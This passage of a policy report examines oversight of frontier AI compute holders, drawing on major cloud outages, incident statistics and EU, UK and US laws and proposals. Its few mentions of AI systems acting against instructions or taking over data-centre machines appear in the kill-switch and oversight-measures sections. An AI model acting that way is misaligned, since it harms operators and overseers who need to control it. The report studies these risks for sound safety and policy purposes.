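A government could hold a reserve of AI chips that does not depend on cooperation from rival providers. A reserve of 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion, assuming $40,000 for each chip, including its share of the building and network. The government could let universities use the chips in normal times and require them to free up capacity in an emergency.

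Such a reserve would lose its value quickly. If the world's compute tripled every year, the reserve's share would fall to a ninth of its original level within two years. The public would also be paying to protect companies that could afford their own reserves. A government could avoid owning ageing chips by buying the right to use rented capacity in an emergency and renewing the contracts each year. It could recover the cost by charging developers, with higher charges for those without their own reserves.

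The government would also have to decide who gets the chips when there are not enough. It could give priority to services whose loss would endanger people, such as an AI system that a hospital depends on, and make interrupted training runs wait. To do this within hours, it would need a list of those services and the number of chips each one needs, and their software would already have to run on the reserve.

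## What outages and the first period of oversight show

Four large outages since July 2024 show how a fault at one technology company can reach thousands of customers despite several layers of backup. They provide little evidence so far on whether oversight helps. The CrowdStrike and AWS outages happened before either regime had designated any provider. The Google and Microsoft outages came about a year after the first EU designations and within four months of the first UK ones, before most of the tests the UK requires were due.

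### Four outages compared

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Where the fault lay | Financial firms affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update, then days of repairs | Software shared by customers worldwide | Banks in several countries |
| AWS, October 2025 | Error in the automated system that manages a database's network address | About 15 hours | One region, in Virginia | Lloyds Banking Group and others |
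| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Power cut, and generators that did not start | 6 hours 8 minutes | One site in London, with effects across the London region | Revolut, the budgeting app Emma and possibly others |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant software defect | 23 hours 50 minutes | Servers shared across the provider | Euronext, Aviva, Taiwanese securities firms and others |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. A faulty update to it crashed more than 8 million computers, according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026), and staff had to repair many of them by hand. This was a common-cause failure, because companies that used the same security software went down together even if they had different cloud providers. Martinez reported in *FCA urges financial services firms to step up defences against CrowdStrike-style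 incidents* that the FCA then urged financial firms to prepare better for such incidents and pointed to their growing dependence on unregulated suppliers. Neither regime has designated CrowdStrike since.

The AWS outage began when an automated system deleted the network address of a widely used database in Virginia. AWS restored the address within about three hours, but other services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. Although the fault was regional, it disrupted thousands of UK businesses, according to RegTech Analyst's *UK finance warned on risks of major tech partners*. A bank that keeps its data in London may still depend on a system in another country.

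### How one London site lost power

Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed account of its October outage. The London site had two main electricity supplies, batteries, diesel generators and a standby connection to the grid. Engineers had disconnected one main supply for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other at 06:53 on 20 October.

The generators should have started in the few minutes before the batteries ran out. But the control system measured voltage on the disconnected supply, which was still live outside the building, so it never sent the start signal. The backup controller ran the same program and had the same flaw. At 07:00 the machines began to lose power.

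The outage lasted more than six hours, but the power was out for only 80 minutes of it. Electricity was back in the data halls by 08:20, but Google took until 13:08 to restore most customers' machines, largely because it had to check and repair storage first.

Google designs the region so that two other zones can take over if one fails. Many customers' work moved to them automatically, but the sudden demand used up much of their free capacity, and some moves failed. Some services in the healthy zones also relied on components in the failed one. This is a small version of the problem forty banks would face if they all switched to provider B at once, even though here the backup machines belonged to the same company and were in the same region.

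During a Google Cloud outage, Revolut's customers could not make card payments, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC customers also reported problems that day, but The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) noted that the link to Google was not confirmed in every case.

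### How Microsoft's safeguards spread the fault

The Microsoft outage involved gateway servers, which direct users' traffic to their mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made these servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

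When servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then became overloaded too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings as reported in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure only to North America. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have kept the problem from spreading worldwide.

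The financial damage was less severe than in the Google outage, because email failed rather than payments. Euronext, which runs several European exchanges, had email disruptions, and the insurer Aviva switched to backups for its earnings calls. One Taiwanese company cancelled a bond transaction and another confirmed trades by fax. An analyst at the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, compared with $400 million to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike outage.

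### Why the companies' own tests missed the faults

Google and Microsoft had both tested the equipment that failed. Google had run a generator test six days before the power cut, and one supply was disconnected because of problems found in that test. Microsoft had tested its gateways under load, but with different traffic and on older machines that were less prone to the defect.

An overseer who checked only whether these companies ran tests would have found nothing wrong. A compute overseer should check whether the tests match the equipment's actual operating conditions. For a training site, that would mean testing the backup power while one supply is under repair, and testing the scheduler on the newest chips at full load.

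Oversight could also help after an outage. Google planned to check the controllers at its other sites with a similar design by 15 November, but it has no authority over Amazon's or Meta's sites. A compute overseer could require every holder with similar equipment to check for the same flaw. Without one, those companies would have to hear about the flaw from Google or the manufacturer and decide for themselves whether to act.

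### What the EU's incident figures count

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) is the first annual analysis of incidents under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms (0.18 per firm), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026).

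Almost a third of the incidents were linked to third parties, according to *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Third parties include other outside organisations as well as technology providers, so the cloud companies' share must be smaller. Only 10% of all incidents concerned cybersecurity.

One shared event can lead many firms to report an incident, so the total is not a count of separate faults. Reported incidents rose in February, April and May 2025 because of events that hit several countries or sectors, including an outage of TARGET2, a payment system run by Europe's central banks, according to nocash.ro. Reporting habits also varied between countries and sectors. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities stressed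 that the total did not indicate structural weakness, since the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited.

UK figures suggest that cloud failures are a small share of reported incidents. The FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026), which answers a request for incidents since 2021, gives 5,313 reports from firms, of which 1,421 involved third parties and 64 involved a cloud provider. But these totals count a brief fault at a small insurer the same as a morning when Revolut's customers could not pay, so they hide the rare failures that affect many firms at once.

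The EU report is most useful as a baseline because nearly all the incidents happened before the first designations in November 2025. Later reports will show whether the share of incidents linked to third parties falls, but the published data are anonymous, so readers will not be able to tell which providers improved.

### What the overseers have done so far

EU overseers have begun examining providers. Their audit of Orange, for example, was still under way in late 2026. Little of this work is public. Recommendations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many the overseers have issued or what they asked providers to change, though a penalty would normally become public.

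Regulators discussed the regime at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they warned about cyber-attacks and expected AI companies to join the list eventually. The report mentions no completed inspections, recommendations or penalties. Francesco Mazzaferro of the European Systemic Risk Board called systemic cyber risk the greatest risk to the whole financial system.

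Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for companies to install security updates, because AI is speeding up the discovery of weaknesses. Such deadlines could reduce break-ins but also make some outages more likely. CrowdStrike's outage came from an update, and Microsoft's defect entered its software through a fix it began to install in July. A deadline would need to leave time for companies to test each update on a few machines first.

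UK regulators planned to spend the first year learning about the risks rather than enforcing the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026). Google's first self-assessment was due a week before its outage. After the outage, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority asked Google for more information.

That request is one of the few visible uses of the new regime. In the commentary *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, technology adviser Neely (2026) argues that the powers' value will depend on whether regulators ask how one zone's failure reached so many banks, and on what they then require. Google has already promised a long list of repairs, so the regulators could add most by checking that it completes them and by testing whether the London region can now lose a zone without wider disruption.

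### Does the regime add more than reports?

Two senior regulatory officials, Francis and Dixon, wrote in *Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system* that the regime "can't and won't end all disruptions". They expect it to make disruption less likely to spread and to help providers restore services quickly. Among the designated companies, Google publicly welcomed the framework, while Amazon and Oracle said they supported its aims.

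Sceptics worry that companies will produce more paperwork without becoming more resilient. In Professional Security's *Rules for reporting cyber incidents*, Michael Murphy of the security company Arqit made a similar point about the UK's new reporting rules for financial firms, saying that "reporting alone can only go so far". He recommended that firms keep control of their own encryption keys, which his company has a business interest in. Encryption can protect data from a provider or an intruder, but it would not have fixed the generators that failed to start at Google or the faulty gateways at Microsoft.

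It is still reasonable to worry that oversight will only add paperwork, because a provider can file every report on time and have a flaw that nobody has looked for. Whether the regimes' tests and inspections do more than that depends on how many weaknesses they find and how many of those the providers fix.

### How to tell whether oversight works

The outages at Google and Microsoft do not prove that oversight failed, because large outages are rare enough for the number in any year to depend heavily on chance. A quiet year would not prove that oversight worked, either. If a provider averages two large outages a year and they occur independently, it would have one or none in about 41% of years even if oversight changed nothing.

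Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 18 major outages at four large internet companies between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. The rate may have risen because the companies became less reliable, but they also run far more machines than in 2020, and the tracker may have become better at finding outages.

There is no good comparison group either. The authorities designated the largest providers, so the companies without oversight were already different. American customers of the same providers are a poor comparison because they often use the same software. If UK regulators persuaded Microsoft to divide its gateways into smaller groups, banks in New York would benefit as much as banks in London.

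Four narrower measures would be more informative.

Overseers need one definition of when an outage ends. Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours if measured until the main impact stopped, but nearly 36 if measured until the company declared the incident resolved. Overseers should also measure when customers' services recover. Revolut was still partly degraded at 17:00, according to Neely, about four hours after Google had restored most machines.

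A second outage from a known cause means that someone did not fix the fault or did not pass on the warning, whereas a new fault may surprise everyone. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Windows Central, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, but some of its repairs have no completion date yet, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026). Another worldwide outage caused by the same gateways in 2028 would be much stronger evidence against the regime than the first one.

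The overseers could publish how many recommendations they have made and how many providers have carried out, without naming providers or describing weaknesses. If providers completed 30 of 40 recommendations, the 75% completion rate would be misleading if the remaining ten included one about an administrator account that can reach every site. The overseers should therefore report the most serious recommendations separately, with the average time to repair.

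**Customers with tested alternatives.** Suppose forty banks depend on one provider. Thirty have a backup on paper, but only twelve have moved real work to it in the past year, so the useful figure is 30%. If those twelve all rely on the same backup and it has room for only eight, the figure falls to 20%. Monzo, which has built a completely separate backup bank, would probably count as having a tested alternative.

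A compute overseer could use all four measures for compute holders, with developers in place of banks. But the measures would mainly track outages, and the financial record contains little about insiders who misuse a provider's machines or about AI systems that act against instructions. For those risks, the overseer could record how long testers controlled a scheduler before anyone noticed, and how many chips they could reach. It should start collecting these figures before it makes its first recommendations, to have a baseline for each holder.

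## Legal routes to oversight of compute holders

No authority in the EU, the UK or the United States has the job of overseeing frontier compute, although several have powers over some of the companies that hold it. Governments could extend the financial regimes to AI developers, use the security laws that protect essential services, or write new rules for AI. Most of the laws and proposals apply to a compute holder because of something it does for others, such as serving a bank or releasing a model. A company that uses its own clusters for its own purposes is therefore the hardest to cover.

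### Designating AI developers for their services to finance

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers critical to the sector. So far the Treasury has designated cloud companies and other technology suppliers, but no AI developer. According to Mondaq, the Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI.

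EU supervisors have been more definite. Marc Andries, the director of joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters on 2 December 2026 that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to join the list "sooner rather than later". The Reuters report, carried by CNA, gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers not yet on the list, but the supervisors it quotes named no company.

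A developer would qualify once enough financial firms relied on it for critical functions. A bank that uses a model to approve loans or block fraudulent payments might count towards the EU thresholds, but one that only uses a chatbot to draft emails would not.

Designation would still cover only the services the developer supplies to finance. If a developer used half of its million chips to serve customers, and 4% of that work came from financial firms, those firms' requests would occupy about 20,000 chips, or 2% of its compute. The overseers could examine somewhat more than that, because banks' requests often run on the same machines, under the same administrator accounts, as everyone else's. But they would have no clear basis for inspecting a separate training cluster or asking what the developer's researchers do there.

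For the EU and UK regimes to cover all frontier compute, legislators would have to give them a new purpose, and bank supervisors would have to deal with problems such as the theft of a model that no bank uses.

Another EU designation has a similar limit. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). The law covers OpenAI because ChatGPT has many EU users, and it addresses risks from the online service, not who controls the clusters that run it.

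### The EU's NIS 2 Directive

Cybersecurity law covers more compute holders because it does not depend on who their customers are. NIS 2 applies to cloud companies and data-centre operators along with sectors such as energy and health. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that had missed the deadline.

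The directive requires companies to manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible for approving the measures. National authorities can inspect a large cloud company, order an audit and give it binding instructions. The maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an administrator account could reach every site, a national cybersecurity authority could order the company to change that, while the Lead Overseer under DORA could only recommend it.

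A cloud company answers mainly to the authority in the member state where it has its main EU establishment. For large American companies this is often Ireland or Luxembourg, so a small country's authority may be responsible for a company that serves the whole EU.

NIS 2 is less clear about internal compute. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes from the term "data centre service". Meta falls under the directive anyway because it runs social networks, and its security duties extend to the systems it uses for its operations. But it is doubtful whether an EU authority could use those duties to inspect a training cluster that the American parent runs in the United States.

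### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK is bringing data centres into its cybersecurity rules, partly to match NIS 2, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government's Bill would amend 2018 regulations that already cover cloud services. The House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), and it was still before the House of Lords when the government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

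Unlike the financial regimes, the Bill expressly covers data centres that serve only their owner. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 10 megawatts of computing equipment for these sites and 1 megawatt for other data centres. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, uses 1.25 kilowatts, 10 megawatts would power 8,000 chips. Any cluster large enough to train a frontier model would exceed this threshold.

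Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would oversee the sites. Operators would have to register, secure their systems, report incidents within 24 hours, and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. The most serious breaches could carry a penalty of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the maximum would be £4 billion, about eight times the most that DORA's daily penalties could total.

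Operators would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. This would meet a compute regulator's needs better than the financial rules do, since those require no separate report on most near misses. Operators might therefore have to report an intruder who nearly copied a model's weights, at least if the attempt affected the systems the data centre depends on.

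AI has become a larger part of the debate as the Bill has gone through Parliament. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government said on 12 October 2026 that it would consider how companies could identify and report near misses. It also said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on responses to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment a week later was meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Later regulations would set out the detailed duties, after consultation with industry.

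### Suppliers and emergency powers in the UK Bill

The Bill could also reduce common-cause failures, because it lets regulators designate critical suppliers to the companies they oversee. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that a supplier may qualify if disruption to it is likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in the UK. A company that supplies the same generator controller or cluster software to many data centres could qualify. A regulator could then address a flaw with the supplier directly instead of asking each operator to find it.

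Designation would have little effect until ministers set the suppliers' duties in further regulations. One submission to the Commons committee objected that the Bill itself gives critical suppliers no baseline duties and so does not address concentration risk in supply chains.

Other amendments would give ministers more direct control. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

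The most drastic proposal was an AI "kill switch". *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea in September 2026, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere.

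That is a good argument against relying on a kill switch to deal with foreign models. It is weaker when the problem is in a British data centre, because an AI system that has taken over machines there would lose them if the operator turned them off, whatever happened elsewhere. The stronger objection is that a shutdown would disrupt everyone else who uses the site. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a technology executive argues that it is more useful to know which logins and network connections an AI agent can use, and to be able to cut off one system without affecting the rest.

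A narrower power to order an operator to disable an account or isolate a cluster would fit this approach. It might not need a separate amendment, since the Bill already lets ministers direct regulated companies to act against national security risks.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

Most frontier compute is in the United States, so American law matters most. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 existing ones. Its report, *The Invisible Backbone*, defines the sector to include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the systems that deliver AI to users. That definition would cover a cluster that its owner uses only for its own models.

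The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect such sectors, has proposed four tests for designation:

- the sector's parts perform a common function;
- disruption would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety;
- existing rules do not manage the risks adequately;
- coordination between government and industry would help.

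The group argues that AI meets all four. It cites the concentration of important models in a few companies, and attacks such as Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

In 2024 the president declined to designate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many sectors and the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The group replies that no existing authority manages AI's risks on the scale needed, and that threats such as the theft of a model's weights have no equivalent in other sectors. But the argument about space applies to much of AI too, since cloud computing and communications networks already belong to other sectors.

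Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mostly bring companies government help. They could receive threat warnings, security software and assistance after an attack, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants designation to bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents, and wants a lead agency to identify the most important companies. It asks Congress to have CISA audit data centres' physical, cyber and staff security and develop enforceable standards for them.

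Audits and enforceable standards would most resemble the financial regimes, but designation alone would not provide them. Without further legislation, the lead agency could share information with a compute holder and advise it, but probably could not order it to close a dangerous account.

AI had not been added to the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors when CyberScoop reported on the proposal to add it. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected government departments to compete to lead the new sector. He also noted that a programme introduced in July lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. This could bring in the largest compute holders without a new sector, but it would not create new inspection powers.

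Singapore has gone further than the EU and UK financial regimes, neither of which requires a licence. Its parliament passed a bill in October 2026 under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need one. A licence gives a regulator direct control over the operator. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover.

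### Using compute providers to watch their customers

Early proposals for AI-specific rules treated compute providers mainly as a way to oversee AI developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, and report suspicious ones. They based this on the rules banks must follow for their own customers.

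Government and industry would agree on a compute threshold and update it as the technology changed. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who exceeded it, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than restricting chip exports, because a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, but a seller cannot take back a chip.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect the models and the infrastructure. As record keepers, they give governments information on who uses large amounts of compute. As verifiers, they check what customers do with it. As enforcers, they act against customers who break the rules, for instance by suspending access.

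A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's data. It knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and roughly how the chips communicate, which helps to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Suppose a rule applies to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second. A customer using 100,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and the provider could see this from its billing records.

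But a customer that split the run between two providers could keep each half below the threshold. A government would have to combine the providers' records to notice the split. It would also have to keep those records confidential, because cloud companies such as Google and Amazon compete with some of their customers in AI.

The United States began to turn these ideas into rules and then abandoned much of the effort. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models that could help with cyber-attacks. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, which also required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which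 he left in place.

The 2023 order also required anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was. The initial threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision often used for training. The duty, which ended with the order, applied whether or not the owner had customers, so it covered clusters that developers built for themselves.

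An export rule from January 2025 would also have set security conditions for some companies that wanted to put large numbers of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

### Why watching customers does not watch the owner

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes four roles for compute providers. The securer role is mainly about the provider's own conduct, while in the other three the provider helps the regulator oversee customers. For example, if Anthropic rents a cluster from Amazon, Amazon can report how many chips Anthropic uses. But when Google DeepMind trains on Google's machines, the provider and the customer are the same company, so Google would be reporting on itself.

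The difference also affects which failures each approach could prevent. Know-your-customer checks could help catch a criminal who rents chips under a false name. They would not reveal an administrator account with access to every site, an employee who copies a customer's model, or leaders who hide a project on the company's own clusters. The providers' records, like a register of compute contracts, would also need protection from spies.

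A compute regime could require providers to report on their largest customers, and have a public authority inspect the providers and check that the reports are accurate. Finance already combines these approaches, with banks checking their customers and supervisors checking the banks.

### The AI Act's rules for model providers

The EU's AI Act regulates developers according to the models they offer. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attacks. The Act puts these duties on the developer even if it rents its machines, so the developer needs its compute provider to secure them.

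The European Commission enforces these rules and has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaking the rules, withholding documents, refusing access to the model or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

However, the Commission's powers focus on the model. It can demand documents and test the model, including through access to its code, but the Act does not expressly let it inspect the data centre. The Commission would also have trouble overseeing a model that a company never releases. According to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when their provider uses them internally. But the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market or put AI systems into service there,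 so an American company with an unreleased model in the United States could argue that the duties do not apply to it.

### Senator Warner's bills

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed two bills: the Secure AI Act, which covers AI models, and the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which covers data centers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes both.

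The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without guidance from the tests. The NSA could not block the release or order changes. The bill would cover only models that developers introduced into commerce, so it would exclude those kept for internal research.

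The data-centre bill would cover internal compute because it applies to any site with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whatever its use. Operators would report electricity and water use, backup power and other details each year, and the government would publish the reports. A compute regulator could use the electricity figures to check what a company says about its chips. But annual totals would not show who controls the chips or what they are used for, and publishing details of backup power could help an attacker choose a target.

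Penalties for a knowing failure or a seriously misleading report could reach $100,000 a day. At $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips earns about $4.8 million a day in rent, so the maximum penalty would be about 2% of that. The draft also names no federal enforcer for states that choose not to enforce the rules themselves, so it is unclear who would collect the penalty there.

King & Spalding considers the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. Until then, federal testing before release is voluntary under a June 2026 executive order.

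### An industry-funded regulator

Several proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American industry body that securities dealers must join. It writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Google proposed a similar body for frontier AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, which the White House was reviewing that month. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports these events and sets out a more detailed design.

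Under Thomas's plan, every company with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to follow the body's rules. The body's staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if their developer used them only internally, which the Secure AI Act does not require. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

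The industry might write weak rules for itself, so Thomas would give independent members a majority on the body's board and let the agency impose its own rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one. The agency could also enforce the rules directly. These protections depend on an agency that understands the technology, and Thomas notes that the SEC lacks the expertise to test models for cyber or biological threats. He would instead build the supervisor around the government's existing AI testing centre.

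Compute providers would fund the body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, but the body would not oversee them as providers. Oracle, for example, could pay a large share of the levy without being a member if it had no model above the threshold. The law would also have to specify whether a company owes the levy on chips it owns and uses itself.

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a skilled AI engineer. If a compute overseer paid that much for each of the 150 people in the earlier staffing example, it would need $150 million a year instead of €30 million. Spread over 12 million H100-equivalents, this would be $12.50 per chip, less than 0.1% of what a chip earns in a year at $2 an hour.

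A full version of the plan would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could start with a voluntary agreement between developers and make federal contracts conditional on following its standards. That would put some pressure on companies that sell to the government, but much less on companies that don't need its business.

### What would reach a company's own clusters

The table compares the main laws and proposals. The last column shows whether each would apply to clusters that a company uses only for itself.

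| Law or proposal | Whom it reaches | What it requires | Who enforces it | Clusters for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regimes (in force) | Designated suppliers to financial firms | Resilience of services to finance | Financial regulators | No |
| NIS 2 (in force) | Cloud companies, data-centre operators and others | Security measures and incident reports | National cybersecurity authorities | Uncertain |
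| UK Bill (before Parliament in October 2026) | Larger data centres and critical suppliers | Security measures and incident reports | Ofcom for data centres | Yes, from 10 megawatts |
| US critical infrastructure (proposed) | The AI sector, including data centres | Incident reports, and security standards if Congress agrees | A lead agency, perhaps CISA | Yes, but with few powers at first |
| US customer checks (drafted in 2024) | American cloud companies | Identity checks and reports on foreign customers | Commerce Department | No |
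| AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | Testing, security and incident reports | European Commission | Uncertain for unreleased models |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Developers that release frontier models | Access for the NSA before release | Attorney General | No |
| Data-centre disclosure (bill) | Sites of at least 25 megawatts | Reports on electricity, water and backup power | States that opt in; otherwise unclear | Yes, but not their workloads |
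| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Frontier developers | Audits and model tests | The body and its supervising agency | Yes for models, not for other uses |

Suppose an American company owns all its clusters, sells no compute, and sets aside 50,000 chips at an American site for a project its leaders keep secret. The financial regimes would not apply, and the UK Bill would cover only the company's British sites. The Secure AI Act would not apply either, because the company never releases the resulting model.

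A FINRA-style body could demand to test the model only if it knew the model existed. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so a shorter project on those chips would stay below the plan's threshold. Once the company was a member, auditors might find the project through the company's other work, but they would be looking for models rather than chips. A company could also use the same chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model without training a new one.

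Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned about the site, if it was large enough, but not about the project. To find the project, an authority would need the right to compare the company's chips with its job records and electricity use at all of its large clusters, even if it had no customers. None of the laws or proposals in the table clearly provides that power. The audits that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would mainly check whether a site is protected against attackers and disloyal staff. They could be extended to include this comparison, but Congress would have to say expressly that they also cover how the owner uses its own machines.

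## What oversight changes and what only lower concentration would change

Every law and proposal described so far would leave the largest compute holders as large as they are. Oversight can make those companies fail less often and recover faster, while lower concentration would reduce the compute lost in any one failure because each company would hold a smaller share. Which helps more depends on whether the feared harm is a large loss of capacity or a single successful break-in.

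### What each duty acts on

The damage from failures at compute holders depends on four quantities, and each duty in the financial regimes acts mainly on one of them.

| Quantity | What acts on it |
|---|---|
| How often a holder fails | Inspections, binding directions, and simulated attacks that lead to repairs |
| How much compute one failure takes away | Separate administrator accounts, updates to one region at a time, and lower concentration |
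| How long recovery takes | Continuity tests, early incident reports, exit plans and reserve capacity |
| Whether holders fail together | Maps of shared suppliers, and warnings to every holder that has the same flaw |

Designation and registers change none of these directly. They tell the overseer where to apply the other duties.

Faster recovery can greatly reduce the harm from failures even if they are as common as before. If a company with 40% of the world's frontier compute stops for three months, the world loses 10% of a year's supply. If a tested recovery plan cuts the outage to six weeks, the loss is 5%.

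### Four holders compared with ten

A simple model shows the extent to which better oversight could substitute for lower concentration. Suppose four holders have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all frontier compute, and each has a 2% chance of failing completely in any year, independently of the others. The 2% is invented, because complete failures of large holders are too rare to estimate the rate. Comparisons between scenarios therefore matter more than the absolute risks.

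This market loses an average of 2% of its compute a year. Lower concentration would not change that average, since with ten holders of 10% each, failures would be more frequent but smaller.

It makes a large difference to the worst years. The four-holder market loses at least 40% if the largest holder fails, which has a 2% chance. If the largest survives, the market can still lose that much if the 30% holder fails together with at least one of the two smaller ones. The total chance is:

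0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.0208, or about 2.1%.

With ten equal holders, at least four would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.003%.

Suppose oversight cuts each holder's failure rate from 2% to 1%. The table also shows what happens if a shared cause, such as a faulty update to software that every holder uses, has a 0.5% chance of stopping them all at once.

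| Market | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 40% | The same chance with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four holders | 2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Ten equal holders | 2% | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| Four holders, failing half as often | 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Oversight halves the average loss, which splitting the market cannot do, but it only halves the chance of a very large loss. To make a very large loss as unlikely as it would be with ten holders whose failures have no shared cause, the four holders would have to fail more than 600 times less often, which no inspection regime is likely to achieve.

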